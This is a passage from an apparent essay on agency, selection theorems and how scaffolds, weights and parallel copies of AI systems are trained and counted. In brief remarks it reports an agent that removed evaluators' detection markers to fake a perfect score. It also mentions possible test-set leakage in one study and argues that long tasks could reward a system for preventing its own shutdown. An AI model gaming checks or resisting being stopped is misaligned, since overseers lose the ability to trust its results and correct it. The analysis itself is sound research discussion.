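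The theorem doesn't determine where to draw the boundary. Whether a regulating set exists depends on the good set and on how the whole closed system evolves, and neither changes when the boundary moves. In the example, the same four states worked for both boundaries. Virgo and colleagues note that their definition treats agent and environment almost symmetrically, and that calling one of them the regulator is a stance the observer takes. With small technical changes, an observer could treat the hotel's booking program as the regulator and the repair system as its environment.

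The result is also less informative than the theorem of Richens and colleagues. With their theorem, a tester who knows nothing about the sticky door can work out its probability from the robot's choices. In the new theorem, the observer supplies the rules for how the environment changes, so the interpretation can't reveal them.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, object that theories of this kind are mainly descriptive, because they start with a successful regulator and don't explain how it arises. They want to separate an observer's summary of a system from the summaries the system itself produces and uses. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* suppresses its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of an oxygen shortage. The difference between warm and cool affects what the cell does next, whether or not anyone observes it.

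In the same way, the letter in the notes file affects the next edit no matter who is watching. This is a good reason to reject the strongest form of the observer-dependent view, which holds that all of a system's structure is a matter of interpretation. But it doesn't show where the boundary is, because the letter has the same effect whether we count the file as part of the agent or part of its environment.

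### An experiment to find agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. An experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn of the change. Choosing right now succeeds with probability 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese switches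 to the left.

Two further experiments show why the mouse switched. In the first, the experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the cheese's location, it had been responding for the sake of the consequences. In the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse should then stop responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, which would show that its position was only a means to the cheese.

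Kenton and colleagues give every ordinary variable a *mechanism* variable, which specifies how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is the mouse's decision rule. Their algorithm tests which mechanisms change when another is changed, and uses the results to label variables as decisions or objectives. They prove that it finds the right decisions, objectives and agents under five assumptions, including that agents choose optimally and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism in ways the agents can respond to.

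The method classifies an installed thermostat as a non-agent because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

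We can try the same test on the repair system by imagining that someone swaps two of its commands, so that "apply" removes an edit and "undo" installs it. The results below are inferences from the definition, not published findings.

| Unit | Response to the swapped commands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, on one call with no sign of the swap | Sends "apply" as before | Not an agent |
| One copy over its whole run | May notice that its edit is missing and send "undo" | Depends on how the observer treats its context |
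| Scaffold alone | Follows the same fixed rules | Not an agent |
| Whole assembly, with notes kept between repairs | May record the swap and send "undo" in later repairs | An agent, if the notes count as part of its decision rule |
| Process that trains the model | Would produce weights that send "undo" | An agent |
| Engineers who redesign the scaffold | Would rewrite the instructions for the tool | An agent |

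The result for the single copy is uncertain because it depends on what "policy" means. Frozen weights compute the same function of the text throughout the run, so if the report of a missing edit is just another input, the copy's rule hasn't changed and it fails the test. However, Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and point out that one can simply tell them. One can also tell a language model, so the same reasoning might count the copy as an agent.

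Their treatment of a program that learns from repeated choices also supports the other answer. They treat the earlier rounds as part of the mechanism, so learning from those rounds counts as a change in the decision rule. If we treat the copy's earlier attempts the same way, the copy passes.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise the method for requiring someone to label certain variables as mechanisms without specifying what makes a variable a mechanism. They describe the mouse example with and without mechanism variables. The algorithm finds an agent only when these variables are included, although both versions describe essentially the same causal model.

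Adaptation can also be a matter of degree. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up forum post, suggests comparing a system's performance with and without a change, for instance by its worst-case regret. The range of environmental changes the system adapts to is then a measure of its robustness. The assembly might cope with swapped commands but not with a test tool that always reports a pass, because the tool's reports would never reveal the problem.

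A frozen model that fails the adaptation test can still satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because that theorem concerns a fixed policy in an unchanging environment. The test is closer to Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents that adapt to changes. To apply that theorem, we would have to count whatever does the adapting as part of the agent. If only retraining can handle a change, the agent would include the training process and perhaps the developers, and part of the causal world model might then be in the developers' heads.

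The test's result still depends on the observer, who chooses which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. When all three variables are included, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its objective. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the observer leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the objective.

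The number of agents can also change. In an actor-critic system, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The full diagram contains two agents, since the critic's objective is accuracy and the actor's is a high prediction. A coarser diagram that omits the predictions contains one agent, which pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate, but they count it as an error when their algorithm merges a human and a robot into one agent because the two have the same objective. The algorithm would merge the lead and the workers for the same reason if they were all trying to make the tests pass.

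### Comparing frames by their predictions

Even if observers have to choose a frame, they can check how well it predicts what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues turn this idea into a score. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among k options, the score is

E[ log π_goal(D) − log(1/k) ],

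where D is the choice the system makes. To find π_goal, they take each possible level of success at the goal and the most random policy that achieves it. They then use whichever of these policies predicts the system best. An agent can therefore score above zero without being perfect. With natural logarithms, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

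We can use the score to compare frames for the repair system. Suppose each fault is equally likely to be in either of two functions, and the notes identify the right one 97% of the time. The second worker edits the function identified in the notes 98% of the time. Its first draft therefore changes the right function about 95% of the time.

| Frame | How often the choice fits the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
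| The assembly, with the goal of editing the faulty function | 95% | 0.49 |
| The worker, with the goal of editing the function in the notes | 98% | 0.60 |
| The worker, with the goal of editing the longer function | 50% | 0 |

An observer can adopt any of these frames, but some predict the first draft better than others, and the best frame depends on what the observer wants to predict. Suppose somebody puts the wrong function in the notes. The worker will probably follow the notes, as the worker's frame predicts. The tests then fail, the lead assigns more work, and the final correction may well be in the right function, as the frame for the assembly predicts. The engineer and the hotel manager therefore have good reasons to use different boundaries, but they agree about what the machine will do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) similarly counts a group as one agent if treating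 its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour.

If an observer may choose any goal after seeing the behaviour, every deterministic system gets the maximum on this score for some goal about its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it wouldn't be very insightful to score a language model against the text it produces. The maximum also rises with the number of decisions and the number of options for each, so a larger unit can score higher because there is more behaviour to predict. A fair comparison has to use the same behaviour in every frame, as the table does.

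A high score doesn't imply low regret either. A system that reliably defeats a goal is as predictable as one that reliably achieves it, so it gets the same score. An assembly that edited the wrong function every time would score 0.69, but its regret would be 1. So even the most predictive frame may pick out a unit to which the selection theorems don't apply.

Whether prediction could ever single out one boundary remains disputed. Virgo and colleagues suggest that researchers might remove the observer by studying every possible division of a system into agent and environment, or by scoring the divisions numerically. If treating something as a unit gave good predictions for almost every purpose, there would be a strong case that the unit is more than a convenience. But predictions would be exactly as good with the unused printer included in the repair system as without it, so researchers would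 also need a preference for smaller units, and they would have to justify it.

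## The view that selection produces useful parts, not agents

The views so far differ on where the agent in the repair system is, but they all rest on the assumption that there is one. Eric Drexler questions that assumption in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. He thinks people imagine advanced AI as a kind of creature because every intelligence they know came from biological evolution. He prefers to think of AI as a resource, a pool of capabilities that people can combine and direct.

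### What developers select

Drexler starts from the principle that what survives depends on how selection works. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that dies before it reproduces leaves no descendants, however sharp its eyesight, so self-preservation is a precondition for everything else. The abilities animals have today helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, or came along with something that did.

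Developers instead select parameters that reduce the error on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably yield useful systems, and datasets that lead to the behaviour they want. None of these criteria rewards an individual system for continuing to exist. Failures are also less wasteful than in nature, because training adjusts the weights a little at a time and even a useless intermediate version contains information that leads to a better one. Unlike bats, which can't acquire feathers from birds, research groups can also copy one another's inventions.

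Many AI systems also lack lasting unity. A compound system may start dozens of models for one short task, with no permanent entity to coordinate them. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models direct such systems, describes an orchestrator that creates its subagents during the task. It gives each one a role, a model, tools and a context, so nobody can list the members beforehand. In Drexler's view, knowledge is what lasts. If developers pool the experience of many deployed copies and send them all the same update, every copy benefits, and no single copy has to persist.

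Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors but need people to look after them. If developers similarly select AI systems for pleasing people, the main danger is that they will please people in harmful ways. His example is social media algorithms that maximise engagement.

Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals. Language models learn goal-directed and even self-protective behaviour from human writing, and developers can build systems that hold on to a goal. He calls this contingent agency, because it depends on particular conditions and design choices. He thinks developers can correct it more easily than a drive that underlies everything a system does. He claims only that some ways of building highly capable systems keep them steerable, not that companies will choose those ways.

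Reinforcement learning seems to be an exception, because developers reward a system for what it achieves over many steps. Drexler replies that people still choose the goal, and that a program that learns to win a game doesn't learn to want to play it. His reply is less reassuring within a single long task. If the system can prevent itself from being stopped before it finishes, doing so raises its score. Training on such tasks could favour a limited form of self-preservation, even though nobody selected the system for surviving beyond the task.

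### Artifacts instead of agents

DragonGod, the commenter who doubted the category of agent, proposed in a review of Wentworth's post that selection theorems should instead be about *artifacts*, meaning anything an optimisation process produces. Examples include the human brain, a trained neural network, the sorting algorithm quicksort and the number 1.41421356237, which Newton's method produces as an approximation to the square root of 2. The number has no inputs, outputs or goals, but anyone who knows how Newton's method works can predict that its square will be very close to 2.

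DragonGod distinguishes constructor theorems from artifact theorems. A constructor theorem starts from an objective and a configuration space, the set of things a selection process can choose from, and derives properties of whatever the process selects. An artifact theorem starts from the product and derives which objectives could have produced it.

The model for both is the theory of algorithms. A method that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time has to distinguish all n! possible orders of n items. Each comparison has two possible results, so the method needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so sorting them takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. The bound applies to the total number of comparisons, whether one processor makes them all or ten share them, so nobody has to decide which processor is the sorter. A theorem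 of this kind about AI systems would avoid the question of which unit it describes.

However, DragonGod offers a programme, not yet a theorem. The existing conclusions would be hard to reach without an interface. For instance, a proof that something contains a world model has to specify what counts as an action. The proposal's other requirement, the configuration space, is more useful because it makes a theorist specify what the selection process could vary. A process that chooses among weights might favour different structures from one that chooses among scaffolds, or among combinations of weights and scaffolds.

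### Drives and competence

Drexler's argument is about drives, which the theorems about world models don't require. In those theorems, the tester supplies the goal as an input to the policy. A system that does nothing until someone gives it a task can meet the condition if it then has low regret on deep goals. Drexler calls this way of working responsive agency and considers it the normal state of current AI. He also expects lasting world models to become valuable as people use AI for more complex tasks. His systems without a self could therefore be the kind of system that the theorem of Richens and colleagues describes.

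A system assembled on demand can also have a policy. If an orchestrator follows a fixed rule for creating subagents and always starts from the same state, then creating them is an internal step of the assembly. The argument for treating the repair system as a single function still applies, even though every subagent is new each time. It stops applying if the orchestrator picks models from a catalogue and the supplier replaces one of them, because the assembly then has a new policy.

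The argument is stronger against predictions that capable systems will resist being switched off. The usual reason for expecting this is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that staying in operation and acquiring resources would help with almost any final goal. Drexler accepts the reasoning but points out that it applies only to systems that act on final goals. The coherence theorems are open to a similar doubt because they assume that preferences don't change over time, don't depend on the route taken to an outcome, and rank every pair of options. DragonGod calls all three assumptions unrealistic.

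Drexler's account of what developers select poses a different problem for the world-model theorems, which apply only to a unit that performs well. If selection acts on parts, we can't assume that it has made any particular part competent by itself or made the whole as good as it could be.

### Two models and two scaffolds

Suppose a company has two models, A and B, and two scaffolds, 1 and 2. It tries each model with each scaffold on the same hundred repairs and counts the successes.

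| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | |

If the company compares whole pairs, it picks model B with scaffold 2. If it averages over the models, it finds no difference between the scaffolds, with 55 successes each. But when the company switches from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2, A makes twenty fewer repairs and B makes twenty more, and these effects cancel in the average. Perhaps scaffold 1 prescribes every step, which helps A but hinders B, while scaffold 2 leaves the planning to the model.

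Choosing a model by its average can lead to a poor choice. A company that picks the model with the better average and tosses a coin for the scaffold gets B with either 50 or 70 successes. Its expected result is 60, no better than A with scaffold 1.

Improving one part at a time can also miss a better combination. Suppose the company starts with model A, compares the scaffolds, and keeps scaffold 1. It then compares the models within scaffold 1 and keeps A. This combination has 60 successes, and changing either part alone would lower that number. If the company had started with B, the same procedure would have led to scaffold 2 and 70 successes.

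When parts interact in this way, selection acts on combinations. Neither model has a score without a scaffold, and the same is true of regret if the agent is the pair. If the scores are percentage chances of success at some goal, and no system with the same interface could do better than 70%, then B with scaffold 2 has zero regret, A with scaffold 1 has a regret of (70 − 60)/70, or about 0.14, and B with scaffold 1 has about 0.29. If a theorem requires regret of at most 0.1, only B with scaffold 2 can qualify, so the theorem's conclusion applies to that pair rather than to B alone.

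Developers may also change one part of a system but measure the performance of a larger unit. Suppose the company keeps scaffold 2 and chooses only between the models. The two scores it compares, 40 and 70, are still scores for a model and scaffold together.

### Training weights inside a fixed scaffold

Much training of AI agents has this form. Ren and colleagues define the improvement of a model as an update that changes the weights and leaves the scaffold as it was. The feedback for the update comes from running the two together. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of public work up to May 2026, writes the policy as

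π_θ(a | o) = LLM_θ(a | harness(o)), with a in A_harness.

Here o is the raw observation, and harness(o) is the prompt the scaffold makes from it. A_harness is the set of actions the scaffold accepts, such as tool calls and commands to start a subagent. Training changes only the weights θ.

In a system with several copies, developers also have to decide which copy deserves credit for a result. The simplest method gives every decision in a run the same credit, R − R̄, where R is 1 if the repair succeeds and 0 if it fails, and R̄ is the average of R over many attempts. If 60% of repairs succeed, each decision in a successful run gets 0.4, even a worker's mistaken edit that another worker had to undo. Each decision in a failed run gets −0.6, however sensible it was. The developers can therefore adjust the weights by measuring only the assembly, without finding out which copy helped. Zhang observes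 that information about any single decision can become harder to extract as runs get longer.

More precise methods exist. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, 23 assign the training signal to individual agents, 10 to roles, 8 to the orchestrator, 5 to single turns and 2 to single messages. The classification doesn't apply to the other 36. Zhang found no method in the collection that explicitly trains a system's decision about when to stop. In the repair system, the limit of twenty rounds would probably remain a rule written by an engineer, which would affect every score but never be improved by training.

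Weights can adapt to the scaffold they train in. If the scaffold always runs the tests, the model can do well in training without learning to request them, and it might submit untested corrections in another product. Zhang reports that most academic methods train the model in a specially built environment and then deploy it elsewhere. The companies behind the coding tools Codex and Claude Code haven't published how they train the models for them, so outsiders don't know how closely the training scaffolds match the ones customers use.

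### Improving both together

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes both the scaffold and the weights in one loop. Its base model is the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the complete record of each run and then either rewrites the scaffold or starts a round of reinforcement learning on the base model's weights. It also picks the training method.

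The researchers tried this on three tasks. In the first, the system reads a summary of a Chinese court case and chooses among 191 criminal charges. In the second, it writes a program for a graphics chip that performs one step of protein structure prediction as fast as possible. In the third, it restores gene-activity data from single cells after the measurement has missed many of the molecules. On each task, the loop first improved the scaffold, then switched to the weights when progress stalled. Higher scores are better on all three tasks.

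| Task | First scaffold | Best with scaffold changes only | Best after changes to weights as well | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Chip program, 1,500 divided by running time in microseconds | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Gene-activity data, quality of the restored data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The relative contributions of rewriting the scaffold and training the weights varied widely. For the chip program, rewriting the scaffold cut the running time only to 12,483 microseconds, and training the weights then cut it to 1,017. For the gene data, rewriting the scaffold produced most of the improvement.

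The results of Hebbar and colleagues cast doubt on their conclusion that weight updates supply knowledge that no change to the scaffold could. The final improvement on the gene data came from two lines of code that round the restored counts to whole numbers and remove negative ones. Those lines would have worked just as well in the scaffold, but the loop never tested them there. On the legal task, the scaffold changes had led to a conventional statistical classifier, and training made the model better at writing that kind of code. Some of the knowledge used to distinguish theft from embezzlement may therefore be in the classifier rather than in the model's weights.

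The legal score may also be too high. According to the paper, the programs the model wrote during training ran on the test cases, so the weights could have adapted to those specific cases. Hebbar and colleagues also did not test training the weights while keeping the first scaffold. Their results show that adding weight training helped after the scaffold had stopped improving, but not how much either change would have achieved without the other.

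Two optimisers that take turns can get stuck, as the company did with model A and scaffold 1. Hebbar and colleagues describe the end point of such a process as a *Nash equilibrium*, a state that neither side can improve by changing alone. They also worry that, because both optimisers rely on the same automatic grader, the scaffold may come to exploit quirks of the current weights, while the weights train on data from a scaffold that will soon change. The resulting pair may score well with the grader and still perform badly once somebody changes either part.

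### A lead with frozen workers

Some developers train one member of a team and leave the others alone. *Kimi K2.5*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a lead model that learns to divide a task into parts and give them to as many as 100 subagents. The subagents are frozen, so their weights don't change while the lead is learning. According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, they come from fixed earlier versions of the model, and the training treats everything they do as an observation from the environment. One reason for freezing the subagents is that a correct final answer doesn't show that each of them did its part well.

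The lead's reward is

r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish.

The main term, r_perf, measures how well the whole system solved the task. With this term alone, the lead tends to do everything one step at a time, so r_parallel rewards it for starting subagents. The lead could collect that reward by starting many pointless subagents, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot reduces the weights on these two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, which leaves only r_perf.

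Moonshot also measures speed in what it calls critical steps. For each stage, it adds the lead's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the lead takes 2 steps and three subagents take 10, 6 and 4, the stage counts as 12 steps. Splitting the longest job into two 5-step jobs lowers the count to 8, but adding a subagent that does no useful work doesn't lower it. In Moonshot's tests, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

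Here the developers chose to treat the lead as the agent and the subagents as part of its environment during training, even though the reward depends on how all of them perform. Freezing the subagents helps keep this environment stationary, as the theorems require. If the lead also had low regret on sufficiently deep goals, and the other conditions held, its policy would contain estimates of how likely these subagents are to complete various assignments. Moonshot hasn't measured regret in this sense.

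Such estimates would concern these particular subagents. If an engineer replaces them with better ones that can handle larger assignments, the lead may keep dividing the work into small pieces when larger ones would work better. The assembly's regret can then rise even though no part has become worse, because the best achievable performance has risen. Training also gave the subagents no new abilities, so any world model they have must come from earlier training.

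Developers have also done the reverse. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes systems in which the main model stays frozen while a subagent learns to search for documents or build a memory for it. In one of these systems, the search agent gets a reward of 1 if the frozen model answers correctly using the documents it found, and 0 otherwise, so its score depends on how another model uses its work. In the repair system, developers could train a copy to write notes and reward it whenever a frozen worker reads them and fixes the fault. The copy might learn to write notes that suit this worker but confuse any other reader, including the engineer.

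### Selection among deployed variants

Companies also compare finished products, drop some and develop others further. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study how fast a population of AI systems can improve in this way. They compare *Darwinian* adaptation, which only selects among existing variants, with *Lamarckian* adaptation, in which variants also learn and pass on what they learn.

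In their mathematical model, every member of a population chooses between two actions, and in each generation one of the actions succeeds for everybody. Only the members that chose it leave copies. All members of a lineage inherit the same probability of choosing the first action. If this action succeeds in 60% of generations, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run chooses it 60% of the time. A lineage that always chose the first action would die out the first time the other one succeeded.

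Lo and Zhao start with a population adapted to a world in which the first action succeeds 40% of the time, and then raise the figure to 60%. One member in 10,000 already has the new ideal probability. Its lineage gains on the others by about 8% per generation, so it needs roughly 114 generations to make up half the population. They measure how far the population's growth falls short of the best possible, and count the generations until this shortfall drops to 1% of its initial size. Darwinian adaptation takes about 145 generations. If the badly adapted lineage also learns, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, the number drops to 22. It falls to about 6 if each generation also tries one random improvement before it learns.

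These figures depend on the parameters that Lo and Zhao chose and don't describe any actual market. The model also doesn't determine the unit of selection, because each lineage inherits a single number, which could represent a set of weights or the configuration of a whole system.

Selection can't spread a variant that doesn't exist. Suppose nobody has yet tried model B with scaffold 2, which would be the best combination. Of the other three pairs, A with scaffold 1 is the best, so a company that keeps only the winner drops model B after seeing it only with scaffold 1. The result also depends on how common each scaffold is. If four out of five products use scaffold 1, A averages 56 successes and B averages 54, so A looks like the better model. B has the higher average only if scaffold 1 has less than three-quarters of the market. This is one reason why Dalla Riva's account of models as organisms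 works best if the models all compete under the same procedure.

Lo and Zhao prove that if systems improve towards a mistaken target, trying more variants only brings them to it sooner. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. One of its agents achieved a perfect score by changing its own scaffold to remove the markers that the evaluators used to detect invented tool calls.

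Persistence may also matter more than Drexler's argument suggests, but for lines of related models rather than individual systems. Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats such a line as something that reproduces when people deploy it, varies through training, and competes for computing power. Lines that gain more copies become more common, whether or not any model has survival as a goal. Being useful isn't necessarily an advantage, because rival lines may benefit from a thriving human population without contributing to it. Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour helpful behaviour if people are more likely to restore helpful systems after a failure, but that this advantage can disappear once systems can restore themselves.

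Drexler's comparison with domestic animals therefore depends on who controls reproduction. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and decide which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the surroundings without such control. Most of the evidence above is about breeder scenarios, since the developers chose the tasks and the rewards.

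For selection to act on a whole assembly, the assembly must also pass on its organisation. In *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, an article from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, the biologist Paul Rainey writes that combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and transmit the way they are organised. The repair system can meet these conditions without any human members. When the company installs it for another hotel, it copies the weights and the scaffold together, so selection can act on that pair. If every installation starts with an empty notes file, new assemblies don't inherit what earlier ones learned from their customers. If the company copies the notes as well, they become part of what it selects.

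## Whether parallel copies form one agent or a team

The unrolling argument turns the repair system into a single function from complaints to corrections, but it leaves out what each copy knows when it acts. The second worker, for instance, never sees the first worker's test. When the members of such a group share a goal, game theorists often describe the group as one player with a poor memory.

### A team as one forgetful player

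Game theory represents a series of decisions as a tree. At each node, a player or chance picks an action, and each end point has a payoff. An *information set* is a group of nodes that a player can't tell apart, so the player has to follow the same rule at all of them. Players have *perfect recall* if they always know which of their own information sets they have passed through and what they did there. Players have *imperfect recall* if, at some choice, they lack information they had at another point or don't know what they chose there.

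*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert a team into a single player. When each member has perfect recall and all members receive the same payoff, one player, the coordinator, can replace them in the game tree and take over all their information sets. The actions, the chance events and the total payoff stay the same. In the repair system, the coordinator acts first with the first worker's knowledge and then with the second worker's, by which point it has forgotten the test. Every combination of deterministic plans for the members is a deterministic plan for the coordinator, and vice versa.

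The conversion also works in reverse. A forgetful player becomes a team when each of the player's information sets goes to a different person and these people share the payoff equally. Treating them as one player again restores the original game. Counting the copies as one agent or as three is therefore a choice of label that doesn't change what they can achieve together. What they can achieve depends on what each copy knows when it acts and on whether the copies can follow different rules.

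Whether parallel copies form one agent or a team can also depend on whether they share a source of randomness. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, one member of a team sees a random bit and sends a single public bit. A teammate and an opponent then both guess the original bit, and the team wins if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. If the members can only toss their own coins, they win a quarter of the time at best. If they toss a coin together beforehand to decide whether the message will be true or inverted, the teammate is always right and the opponent is right half the time, so the team wins half the time.

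### Copies that can't tell themselves apart

Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, distinguish two kinds of imperfect recall. A *forgetful* player doesn't remember what it saw or did, but has a separate rule for each decision. An *absentminded* player can't tell whether it has already faced the present decision, so it has to use the same rule each time.

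The standard example is a driver on a motorway with two exits that look alike. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver can't remember whether an exit has already gone by. Always leaving earns 0 and never leaving earns 1. A driver who continues with probability c at each exit earns on average

4c(1 − c) + c²,

which has its maximum of 4/3 at c = 2/3.

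Fox and colleagues prove that a player who isn't absentminded never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one against given opponents. An absentminded player, like the driver, may need to randomise.

The two workers in the repair system have the same weights but different assignments, so they can follow different rules and are together merely forgetful. They would be absentminded if the control loop gave both exactly the same text. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case, in which a company puts a recommendation program on many phones that can't contact one another during the day. If the program is deterministic, every user sees the same content and the company learns very little about what people like, so each phone should choose at random.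 The paper suggests it can be useful to treat all running instances of one program as a single agent, even though they have different information.

### Before the run or inside it

One can judge a forgetful player's plan from the *ex-ante* standpoint, by its expected result before the game begins. One can also judge it from the *de se* standpoint of a player who has reached a certain information set, by the expected result from there onwards.

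Suppose the control loop starts a backup worker in 1% of repairs, and the worker always chooses a useless edit when a perfect one is available. Correcting this mistake raises the chance of success from 0 to 1 once the worker has started, but by only 0.01 when calculated before anyone knows whether it will start.

Emanuel Tewolde and co-authors, in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), prefer the ex-ante standpoint for AI systems and teams. They grant that the other standpoint may suit people, who care about how their choices affect their current selves. But they argue that an AI system or a team should choose based on the overall result, even if each decision controls only a small part of it. They also argue that the ex-ante standpoint avoids a technical problem. If a plan never leads to some information set, the choice there doesn't affect the ex-ante result. To evaluate that choice from inside,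 the player would need beliefs about a situation the plan rules out, and there are many ways to form them.

The selection theorems also measure success from the start of a run, so their regret is ex ante. Low regret is therefore weak evidence about copies that rarely run. If every other repair succeeds, the system with the useless backup worker has a regret of only 0.01.

### Two copies and two bits

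Suppose two copies each receive a random bit, and each has to output the other's bit. The pair succeeds only if both outputs are right. A central controller that receives both bits can swap them, so V* is 1.

Without messages, the first copy's output can depend only on its own bit, which carries no information about the second copy's bit. The first copy is therefore right half the time whatever rule it follows, so the pair can succeed at most half the time. If both copies guess at random, they succeed a quarter of the time. If each outputs its own bit, both are right whenever the bits are equal, which is half the time. That is the maximum, yet the regret against the central controller is still (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5.

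Messages change which policies are available. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) writes a copy's policy without messages as π(a | h), where a is its action and h is its own history. With messages, the policy becomes π(a | h, m), where m stands for the messages from the previous step.

| Messages before the copies answer | Best chance of success | Regret against the central controller |
|---|---|---|
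| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| From the first copy to the second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In both directions | 1 | 0 |
| In both directions, with each message lost one time in ten | 0.905 | 0.095 |

With a one-way message, the second copy is always right, but the first still has to guess, so the pair does no better than before. In the last row, both messages arrive 81% of the time. Otherwise at least one copy has to guess, and the pair succeeds half the time.

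One-way messages are enough if only one copy has information that the other needs. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) gives an example in which chance picks one of n options and a player has to name it twice. The player sees the option before the first answer but has forgotten it by the second. With perfect recall the player always succeeds, and without it the probability of success is 1/n. In a team version, two workers could both have to edit the one faulty function out of ten, when only the first worker knows which it is. Without communication they succeed one time in ten, a regret of 0.9, which a note from the first worker to the second would eliminate.

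Berker and colleagues define the *value of recall* as the best payoff with perfect recall divided by the best payoff without it, which is 10 for these workers. For the two bits, the value depends on how one draws the tree. If the first copy sees its bit and answers before the second copy sees anything, perfect recall gives the second copy the first one's bit, but not the reverse. The effect is the same as a one-way message, and the value of recall is therefore 1. If the tree includes an earlier stage at which both copies receive their bits, perfect recall gives each copy both bits, and the value is 2. Berker and colleagues warn that the distinction between forgetting something and never having known it can become unclear in this way.

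Team members who don't share all their information can sometimes do as well as a central controller who has all of it. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) describe a game in which someone rolls a die with faces 0, 1 and 2, and Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. They win by matching if the number is even and by differing if it is odd. If neither sees anything, they can always match, which wins two times in three. If Alice learns whether the number is 2 and Bob sees Alice's coin, they still can't win more often. A central controller with all their information couldn't either, because it would still be unable to tell 0 from 1, so their regret against that controller is zero.

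### Two copies and two files

In the next example, nothing is random. Two copies with the same weights receive the same text, so neither has private information. Each has to choose file A or file B, and they succeed if they choose different files. A central controller can always succeed by assigning a different file to each copy.

Two deterministic copies always choose the same file, so they always fail and their regret is 1. If each chooses file A with probability p, independently of the other, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, so their regret is at least 0.5. The problem quickly gets worse with more copies. Ten identical copies that choose independently among ten files all choose different ones only about 0.04% of the time. Real systems have such collisions too. In Anthropic's Fermat project, three agents registered the same milestone.

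The copies need private randomness here, because if both read the same random number and apply the same rule, they choose the same file again. The team with the eavesdropping opponent instead needed shared randomness, from a coin that its members had tossed together.

The example also shows why one has to judge the copies' common rule rather than a single copy's choice. Suppose that both copies choose at random and one considers always choosing A instead. *Causal decision theory* evaluates the change at this one decision and holds the other copy's behavior fixed, so the pair would still succeed half the time and the change seems harmless. *Evidential decision theory* treats the choice as evidence that the other copy, in the same information set, will also choose A, so the chance of success falls to zero. If the change comes from an update to the shared weights, it affects both copies, and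 the evidential calculation is the right one.

A simple remedy is to number the copies in their prompts. They can then follow different rules, such as "the first worker takes A and the second takes B", and no longer need to randomise. Identical robots can also act differently if they are in different places and so receive different observations. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) describes teams of identical robots that all run one shared network, each on its own local observations.

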